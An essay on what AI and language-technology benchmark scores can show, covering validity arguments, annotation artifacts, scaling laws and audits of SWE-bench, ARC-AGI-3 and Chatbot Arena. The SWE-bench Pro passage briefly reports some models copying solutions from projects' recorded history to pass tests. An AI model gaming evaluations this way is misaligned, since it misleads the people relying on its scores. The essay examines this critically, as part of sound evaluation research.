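Church and Kordoni want to keep shared tests, and they recommend following the example of TREC, the document search workshops that grew out of the same tradition as DARPA's contests. In one recent task, TREC's organisers compared families of methods and found that neural language models did best, other neural networks second and traditional methods last. That ranking is more useful to a newcomer than the name of the winning team. Participants must also sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results, although Church and Kordoni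 admit that many find it hard not to boast.

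## What a higher benchmark score can and cannot show

A benchmark score measures how one system did on one set of test items. People usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that computers understand English better than they did last year. That conclusion needs further premises, which papers seldom state. Since 2018 several researchers have tried to spell out these premises, and they disagree about how many are defensible.

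### From a dataset to an ability

Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, distinguishes a task from the dataset that represents it. A task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, described in words such as "say whether the second sentence follows from the first". Schlangen calls this verbal description intensional. The dataset is an extensional description, a finite list of inputs with their correct outputs. Every item in a dataset can be correct while the dataset represents its task badly. If a collection contains only pictures of giraffes, a system trained on it may describe giraffes very well without having been tested on pictures in general. Researchers have standard ways of checking that the items are correct, but no settled way of showing that a dataset represents its task.

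Some tasks are useful in themselves, such as translation. For others, a correct answer has no value to anyone, and researchers set them because they think that doing well requires some interesting ability. Schlangen reconstructs the argument that papers about such tasks leave implicit:

1. To be good at task $T$, a system must have a set of capabilities, $C_T$.
2. Competent speakers have these capabilities and use them in using language, so $C_T \subseteq C_L$, where $C_L$ is everything that a competent speaker can do.
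3. A model that is good at $T$ therefore models part of what speakers can do.
4. Improving such models is therefore progress towards a model of language competence.

Premise 1, that task $T$ requires a particular capability, is the easiest to attack. It fails if a system does well at $T$ without some piece of information that the task was supposed to require. The premise also has to be specific enough that it could be false, as in "task $T$ requires working out the grammar of a sentence". "Task $T$ requires the ability to do task $T$" is true of any task, so it is uninformative. The last step also requires that what a model learns from $T$ helps with other tasks that use the same capability. Schlangen found little systematic research on this, and no theory of how language competence divides into parts that a system could learn separately.

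He also points out that people who take an intelligence test have learned to think elsewhere, whereas the NLP benchmarks of the time supplied the training data as well as the test. A high score therefore showed that an algorithm could learn a skill from a particular dataset. Today's large language models learn mostly from general text, and testers often test them without any further training. That brings benchmarks closer to intelligence tests, as long as that text did not include the test items.

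*Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, distinguishes progress through better models from progress through better datasets and better tasks. In visual question answering, a system answers questions about a picture. Soon after the first large dataset appeared in 2015, researchers found that systems could score competitively without seeing the pictures, because many of the answers could be guessed from the questions alone. Others then built a less biased dataset. Such an improvement can make scores fall, so someone who watched only the scores would mistake it for a setback.

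### Reading one sentence out of two

The best-known failure of premise 1 concerns natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true, or false given the premise. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid online workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

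Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should not do much better than chance. Yet it scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

The workers' habits had revealed the labels. They often wrote false sentences by adding "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping. They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a purpose or a cause, and sentences that had to be true by replacing a specific word with a general one. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this. Their example premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answer was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong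 signs of a true hypothesis.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which the one-sentence program had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best full system they tried scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded, correctly, that researchers had overestimated progress on the task. But the one-sentence program gets every hard item wrong by definition, so a system that labels 72.7% of them correctly must be using the premise. The original score reflected both the ability that researchers wanted to measure and the ability to detect the workers' habits.

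*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a similar program did clearly better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), researchers asked people to write hypotheses that would fool a current system, and programs that saw only one sentence did poorly on the resulting dataset. These results concern systems trained on these particular datasets and are not evidence about the leading models of 2026. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such clues in hypotheses written by language models too.

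### Tests of general ability

A better dataset can repair a flaw of this kind. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) raises an objection that applies to every dataset. Its title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, which the paper compares to benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities. Every dataset is finite and was collected by particular people, in a particular place, for some purpose. General abilities such as "language understanding" cover an open-ended range of situations. A score on a dataset therefore cannot measure a general ability, however many items the dataset contains.

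The builders of GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licences and data formats. Half of the main tasks they kept are versions of the inference task, and all are in English. In a 2011 version of the image benchmark ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States. People still drew very broad conclusions from such benchmarks. In January 2021, a Microsoft system passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and the company called this an important milestone "toward general AI".

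A finite dataset can still support a general conclusion. A pollster can estimate the opinions of a whole country from a thousand interviews because she can draw people at random from a known population. Nobody has a list of all the uses of language to draw from, and GLUE was not designed to approximate one. The objection is therefore about sampling, and it is stronger against some benchmarks than others. A test that covers forty languages and many kinds of conversation supports a broader conclusion than GLUE does, even if it never supports a claim of "language understanding" without qualification.

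In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that a test of broad ability is possible if its builders meet certain conditions. They should show that success on the test correlates with success on a range of real tasks, state what prior knowledge the test assumes, and make sure that nobody can get a high score just by using unlimited training data. Raji and colleagues would rather keep benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks and study broad abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

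*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes too far in claiming that benchmarks are of no value for inferring a cause, intelligence, from its effect, a right answer. Doctors infer causes from symptoms by asking what else could have produced them, and the same method works for benchmarks. On SNLI, the program that read only one sentence of each pair tested whether that sentence was enough to get the right answer. Where that program fails and a full system succeeds, we can rule out that explanation of the system's right answer.

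### Scores and assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure, which they adapt from the theory of psychological and educational tests. On their account, validity is a property of what somebody concludes from a test, so the same test can support one conclusion and not another. If $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of assumptions and $I$ is the intended inference, then

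$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

They reach a defensible conclusion in four steps:

1. Say exactly what the inference is.
2. List the assumptions that would make it valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against each one.
4. Narrow the inference until the evidence supports it.

As with Lakatos's failed predictions, a false conclusion from an accurate measurement shows only that some assumption in $A$ is wrong.

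Ordinary machine learning needs only the simplest inference. The score is an average error over the $n$ test items, where $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is, and researchers use it to estimate the expected error on new items from the same source:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \quad\text{as an estimate of}\quad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions.

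| Validity | What it allows one to conclude | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The system will do about as well on new items from the same source | The test items are independent draws, there are enough of them, and they played no part in building the system |
| External | The result carries over to related benchmarks | Results are stable across related datasets and scoring rules |
| Content | The result holds for the task as people describe it in words | The problem, the items and the scoring rule represent that task |
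| Consequential | The system with the best score is the most useful one in some application | The score reflects the costs and benefits of its predictions there |
| Auxiliary | Nobody could do much better | Teams tried varied methods and had all the relevant information |

In the final version of their paper, Freiesleben and Zezulka replace the terms internal, external and content validity with generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization inferences.

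Between 2010 and 2015, the lowest error rate in the annual ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Computer vision researchers wanted to infer that error rates on ImageNet reflect error rates on image classification in general.

Internal validity is fairly good but not perfect. Each class has about 100 test images, enough for stable estimates. But researchers used the same images for years and chose new designs based on earlier scores, which violates the assumption that the images played no part in building the systems.

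External validity is mixed, since systems mostly keep their ranking on other image collections but score much lower. The lower scores are the more damaging result because researchers wanted to infer error rates.

To have content validity, the benchmark must represent what people mean by image classification. Its 1,000 classes include 120 breeds of dog. About a fifth of the images could carry several labels, but only one counts as correct. To compensate, the contest accepts an answer if the right label is among the system's five guesses. For a photograph of a dog in a street labelled "miniature schnauzer", a system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. A system that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, though its guesses make far more sense.

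Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore use benchmark scores to infer how systems rank, but not their error rates. A system that does better on ImageNet is probably better at classifying images, which is enough for engineers choosing between two designs. But they can't tell from the scores how far either design is from doing the job.

GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading physical forecasting model on several measures of the benchmark WeatherBench. At longer range, however, its forecasts tend to be too smooth, because the usual scoring rules favor blurred forecasts and often penalize a missed storm too lightly. A forecaster who issues storm warnings therefore can't choose a model by these scores alone. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out by the age of 15, and all did poorly. This doesn't show that lives are unpredictable, because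 the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found causes that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family.

The framework doesn't set a threshold for how much evidence is enough. It also works only if someone can define what a task like "image classification" covers, and Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that the phrase is vague. It is mainly useful for making claimants commit to a specific conclusion, so that critics can challenge a specific assumption behind it.

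### What users pay for

Even a valid score may leave out most of what a user cares about. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) borrows from economics and treats a leaderboard as a customer whose satisfaction depends only on a system's rank. That satisfaction rises only when one system overtakes another, regardless of what the system costs to run. A real customer gains a little from every improvement in accuracy, and also cares about price, speed and whether the system copes with unusual input.

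Suppose the best simple systems reach 81% accuracy on some task and the record is 92%. A light system that reaches 85% might suit many users, but researchers have little reason to build it because it wouldn't set a record. That can be costly for users. Say a company has 1,000 messages to classify, and the record system costs $10 to run and the light one 50 cents. If each mistake costs the company 5 cents, the record system costs $10 plus $4 for its 80 errors, or $14. The light system costs 50 cents plus $7.50 for its 150 errors, or $8. The record system is cheaper only if a mistake costs more than about 14 cents.

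Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that researchers build smaller, faster systems anyway, because users want them. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of BERT's performance on language-understanding tests. So their argument does not prove that leaderboards stop useful work, only that the top-scoring system may not be one that anyone should use. As a modest remedy, they propose that leaderboards require every entrant to report size, speed and energy use, so that users can rank the systems according to their own priorities.

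### The wrong hill

These objections all concern how to read particular scores. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) ask whether a whole field can improve its scores every year and still be heading for the wrong place. Someone who keeps walking uphill in fog will reach the top of something, but perhaps only a small hill beside the mountain. Bender and Koller distinguish judging a field bottom-up, by the problems it has solved, from judging it top-down, by whether solving those problems leads to its distant goal. Judged bottom-up, NLP was doing very well.

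Bender and Koller draw their evidence from history. Researchers who wrote grammars by hand, and later those who used statistics, felt they were making constant progress until they met problems their methods could not handle. Bender and Koller accept that nobody can be sure whether a field is climbing the right hill except in hindsight, much as Branahl says of the state of a research programme. In the meantime, they recommend habits such as testing a model on several tasks and analysing its successes as carefully as its errors.

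They also had a specific reason to suspect the hill of 2020, which was the training of ever larger models to predict text. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns things outside language.
2. A model that learns only to predict text sees only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.
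4. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this by imagining a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them from the patterns in their messages. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say. They gave a similar request to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

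Today's chatbots answer such questions sensibly, but this does not refute the argument, because premise 2 no longer describes them. Developers also train them on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running computer programs. Premise 3 is doubtful too. Bender and Koller admit that a large collection of computer code contains tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner that recognised these tests would have partial access to meaning. Ordinary text contains many similar clues, such as a recipe followed by a comment on how the cake turned out.

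They also considered what would follow if a program that had never seen a translated sentence learned to translate as well as programs trained on translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their view, but that perhaps accurate translation does not require understanding. Lakatos would recognise this move, which keeps the core claim by revising what counts as a test of it, and so means that no test score could settle the dispute.

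How well the argument works as a warning about direction depends on the field's goal. Bender and Koller mention several goals, including a system that passes the Turing test by conversing like a person and one that captures the meaning of English, Arapaho, Thai or Hausa "to a linguist's satisfaction". Text prediction turned out to work very well for the first. Its value for the second is much less clear, because a model can produce good Hausa without giving linguists an account of the language.

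### Is a record a novel fact?

Lakatos never discussed leaderboards, so applying his test to them means extrapolating from his definitions. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) offers a partial precedent by comparing families of models with research programmes. For example, researchers committed to deep learning may blame a failure on too little data or computing power and keep the approach, just as Newton's followers blamed unseen planets.

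A higher score alone is not a novel fact in Lakatos's sense, much like his example of a second white swan. When System B beat System A on the film-review test, no earlier theory had made B's score improbable, and everyone expected somebody to beat the record soon.

A paper that reports a higher benchmark score often contains no theory to test. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis complain that modern models make no assumptions about language and produce no hypotheses about it, so they can be wrong only in their performance. A long series of small records resembles the repeated confirmation of very similar ideas, which Doerig and colleagues describe as a sign of degeneration. But "degenerating" is too harsh for work that was never presented as a theory. An engineer who shows that a method works has learned something, which counts as progress by Bird's standard but not by Lakatos's.

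A result could count as progress for Lakatos if the researchers had said beforehand what pattern their idea implies. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that machine learning researchers should judge papers this way, by checking whether real models show the "signatures" an idea implies. One of his examples is mixup, a method that trains a network on blends of two examples and the same blend of their labels. If the idea behind mixup is right, the network's output should change steadily as one example fades into the other. A small laboratory can check this without beating any benchmark record.

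The clearest forecasts in the field came from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the error of language models in predicting the next piece of text, called the loss, falls smoothly according to

$$L \propto C^{-0.05},$$

where $C$ is computing power. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a fall of about 11%. Such a formula can fail, since the loss of the next, larger model might level off. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with a small fraction of the computing power.

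An even better case for Lakatos is a correction to the first formulas. Kaplan's team had recommended using additional computing power mostly to train larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted new curves, which implied that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters. According to the new curves, a model with a quarter as many parameters, trained on over four times as much text, should do better with about the same amount of computation. They built this model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The earlier law had made this result unlikely, so it counts as a novel fact even in Lakatos's original sense.

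Research on scaling also had something like a positive heuristic, because researchers knew what they would build next without waiting for an anomaly. In these respects it was a progressive programme, and researchers used benchmarks to check its forecasts. Diaz-Rodriguez lists Hoffmann's paper as an example of benchmark-driven engineering, yet elsewhere names scaling laws among the predictions he wants to reward. Hoffmann's paper shows that the same work can be benchmark-driven engineering and also make such predictions.

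The credit these formulas deserve is limited. Researchers found the exponent by fitting a curve, as Bohr's followers found $m(m+1)$, but unlike Bohr's followers, they then predicted results they had not yet seen. The formulas forecast loss far better than they forecast which abilities a larger model will have. They also describe how models respond to resources and include no claims about any language.

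### The theorems of 2026

By late 2026 the critics had to account for a different kind of evidence. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the method came from his own unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. In November a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). AI also helped settle the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859,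 that month.

These results answer the suspicion that rising scores reflected little more than tricks with datasets, because open problems have no answer key and contain no clues left by paid workers. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* objected that benchmarks cannot detect new insights, because their questions have known answers. That remains true of the benchmarks, but researchers used such tests to help develop systems that later produced new mathematics.

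A proof also doesn't depend on most of the assumptions in Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, because the proof itself is what mathematicians wanted. *Progress over Points* (2025) argues for benchmarks that likewise produce what researchers want directly. Its example is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where every record is a usable improvement in training.

It is harder to say how much credit benchmarks deserve, since the winning systems also had enormous budgets. The proofs do not explain how the systems found them, so Church's complaint about insight still applies to the systems, even if mathematicians learn a great deal from the proofs. Schlangen's question about language also remains open, since a model that can prove theorems may not help linguists explain how people understand sentences.

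A system's proof of a theorem also doesn't show how well the system will do another task. Published successes leave out the problems that the same systems failed to solve, so they are a poor guide to reliability even within mathematics. A hospital that wants a system to summarise patients' notes would learn more from checking a few hundred of its summaries than from its proofs.

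## Audits of benchmarks, leaderboards and papers

Critics of benchmarks have mostly argued from examples, such as a program that labels pairs of sentences after reading only one of them. An example shows that a fault can happen, but not how often. To measure that, someone has to check a sample of papers or tests against a chosen standard and count the faults. Since 2021, several teams have published such counts for language technology.

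### How translation researchers compare systems

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. They searched the main computational linguistics conferences for titles that mentioned translation and kept the papers that compared the quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they noted which automatic scores the researchers used, whether people also judged the translations, whether the researchers tested score differences for statistical significance, and whether they copied a rival's score from an earlier paper instead of running the rival's system.

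The usual score is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one written by a person. It appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used no other score, rising to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new scores and reported that these agreed better with human judgement. Of the new scores, 89% were never used in a later translation paper at these conferences.

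The share of papers that included a significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Copying scores was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. In those two years, 38 of 218 papers relied on BLEU alone, compared their scores with copied ones, ran no significance test, did not use the standard tool for calculating BLEU, and compared systems that had used different data.

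Marie and colleagues then showed how much these faults could matter, using entries from a 2020 translation contest. One system's Japanese-to-English output scored 25.5, but it scored 27.8 after they changed how the scoring program handled punctuation and word boundaries. A researcher who copied the 25.5 and calculated her own score the second way would appear to gain 2.3 points without translating anything better. Even a statistically significant difference in BLEU can conflict with other evaluations. One contest entry scored significantly higher than another, 26.6 to 25.5, but a different automatic score put the two about level, and human judges ranked the lower-scoring entry first.

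The audit has some weaknesses. The team did not report checking how often two readers would code a paper the same way, though most of the questions were factual. They counted a paper as having run a significance test if it ran one for at least one comparison, which makes the field look more rigorous than it is. They also assumed that a paper had not run a test if it did not mention one, which makes the field look less rigorous.

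The audit shows that many translation papers lacked the evidence to support their claims. Marie and colleagues accept that the claims may often have been true. Their count also cannot show whether the faults sent translation research in a worse direction. Showing that would require finding a method that spread because of a spurious gain, or a good one that researchers dropped because of a spurious loss. In the same years, the field moved to neural networks, which improved translation enough for ordinary users to notice. A two-point error in BLEU matters much less when the real gain is large.

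### Complaints that disappear

Dhar and colleagues audited the critical literature, sorting 257 papers on evaluation into 22 concerns. Two language models labelled each paper using written definitions of the concerns, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers checked all 257 results by hand. They then compared the 177 papers from before 2022 with the 80 from 2022 to 2024.

The share of the papers on reproducibility grew from 1.7% to 15.0%, while the share on whether a better score leads to a more useful system fell from 8.5% to 2.5%. Seven concerns had no papers in the later period, including accidental clues that let programs guess labels, whether scores capture relevant properties of language, and two concerns about statistical tests.

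A concern may vanish because researchers have solved it, made the remedy routine, or forgotten it. Dhar and colleagues looked for signs that remedies had become routine in the checklists that authors complete when they submit papers to the ACL and NeurIPS conferences. The ACL checklist covers 8 of the 22 concerns, and the NeurIPS checklist covers 6 of those 8. Only two of the seven concerns that vanished appear on either list, so routine does not explain the other five. Neither checklist has a question about whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after.

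The zeros are less reliable than they look, because 80 papers is a small sample to divide among 22 concerns. If 2% of all such papers still discussed a concern, a random sample of 80 would contain none about one time in five. Researchers were still studying accidental clues in 2024, when a paper found them in sentences written by language models. Dhar and colleagues describe their collection as representative, not exhaustive. It shows how attention shifted among the papers they chose, but not whether anyone repeated an old mistake as a result.

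### How benchmark builders justify their tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmarks are made. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

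For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the ability it was supposed to measure, the task used to test it, the scoring rule, and the claims its builders made. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
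- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used a complete task from real life.
- 38.2% took items from human exams or other existing sources.
- 16.0% of the papers gave a margin of error or a statistical test when they compared models.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its builders said it measured.

Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of borrowed questions with AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model will do with larger ones.

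To test the coding, the team had reviewers read 46 of the papers twice. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. With this much disagreement, a gap of a few percentage points between two of these figures is meaningless, but the finding that most papers gave no margin of error still holds. The reviewers could also judge only what a paper reported, and a careful builder may have run checks that the paper left out.

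When a benchmark has no stated justification, readers have to find out for themselves whether the test is good, and most people who quote a score do not try. The benchmark may still be good, since someone could write a good test of arithmetic without defining arithmetic.

### How long a benchmark stays useful

Even a well-made test stops being useful for comparison once the best systems all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score on each leaderboard, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, and asked whether the gap was larger than chance would produce on a test with $n$ items:

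$$S = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s_1 - s_5)^2}{SE^2}\right), \qquad SE^2 = \frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the five best systems have nearly equal scores and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues called a benchmark highly saturated if its $S$ was 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual statistical formula divides by $n$, but the team divided by $\sqrt{n}$ to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the five best systems on the invented 1,000-sentence film-review test score between 86.0% and 88.4%. The index is then 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. Dividing by $n$ would give 0.08, which counts as low. When the team tried this change on the real benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, though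 the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

Twenty-three researchers also coded the design of each benchmark to see which features went with slower saturation, and found two. Benchmarks with more items had lower indices, though partly because the formula gives a lower index when $n$ is larger. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Tests that asked for free answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests, and multilingual tests seemed to have an advantage mostly because they were newer. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated on average, but the simple trend with age was too weak to rule out chance.

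The team also found no benefit from keeping test items private, and advised benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice may be right, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Even if privacy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be a good sign. If a test is valid and every leading system scores nearly perfectly, the field has learned to do the task. The index gives the same result when five systems are stuck at the same mediocre score, which the researchers call stagnation.

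### ARC-AGI-3

Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles devised by François Chollet, among the tests that stayed unsaturated for a long time. Its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, did not stay unsaturated nearly as long. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs these tests, announced it on 25 March 2026. A system has to explore an unfamiliar environment without being told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

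AI models went from very low to nearly perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in less than six months. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). In September, its GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026).

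The two September figures come from different setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses features designed by the model's own provider, which preserve the model's private reasoning between steps and summarise a conversation that grows too long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had criticised the standard setup for discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and cutting off the oldest part of the record, although OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise older material.

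ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup makes the comparison fair. Both sides have a point, because the setups measure different things. A customer who will use the model with OpenAI's own software should care more about the 99.9% score, while someone comparing two models under identical conditions needs the standard one. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

The standard setup also still separates systems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026). On the adapted setup, the two versions of Astra are 0.1 points apart, and no later version can score above 100%. A headline that ARC-AGI-3 has been beaten is therefore true only of the adapted setup.

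### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. Its builders collected reported faults from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the repairs programmers had made. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair. The model's repair counts only if the code then passes automatic checks that the model cannot see.

In 2024 OpenAI suspected that some SWE-bench tasks were unfair and paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three developers judged each task, and one objection was enough to remove it. They removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the tests would reject correct fixes or the issue description was too vague. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the final selection, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. OpenAI already warned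 in the announcement that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the material.

Developers of leading models soon routinely reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified. After the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI audited the benchmark a second time. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), the company gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

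The first was that 59.4% of the audited tasks were still faulty. In one, the checks looked for a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the report, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so the rate may differ for the other 362. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%.

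The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair, or details of the task's wording, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it recalled a setting that was in a project's release notes but not in the task description.

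OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected real gains in ability. This is reasonable for the last few points, but it does not explain the whole climb from 33.2%, since those 31 tasks are worth about six percentage points. Contamination may have helped on other tasks too, but OpenAI did not estimate how many. It also described the benchmark as a strong signal of progress in its early days. The research organisation Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks, though it labels the test "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

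OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter marked 286 of the tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents, judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken. OpenAI therefore estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

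A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so the record of 80.3% means that models were passing many of them. Some checks accepted incomplete repairs. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, and the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Faults in a benchmark can thus raise scores as well as lower them, and their net effect on a ranking is hard to predict from the fault rate.

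The two audits of SWE-bench Verified also show how much a fault rate depends on where the auditors look. In 2024, three developers reviewed each of the 500 tasks, and all 500 were approved. Eighteen months later, reviewers who concentrated on the tasks a good model kept failing found faults in 82 of them.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids several of these problems because it has no fixed questions. Since 2023 anyone has been able to type a request, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators, now called LMArena, turn the votes into ratings with a standard statistical model. A model rated $r_A$ beats one rated $r_B$ with probability

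$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the Arena using records of about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They had a stake in the result, since most of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of those models to voters less often than competitors' models.

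Their main finding was that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the team counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from universities. The counts are estimates, because the team identified the owners by collecting 5,800 contests themselves and recording how the anonymous models answered questions about who had made them.

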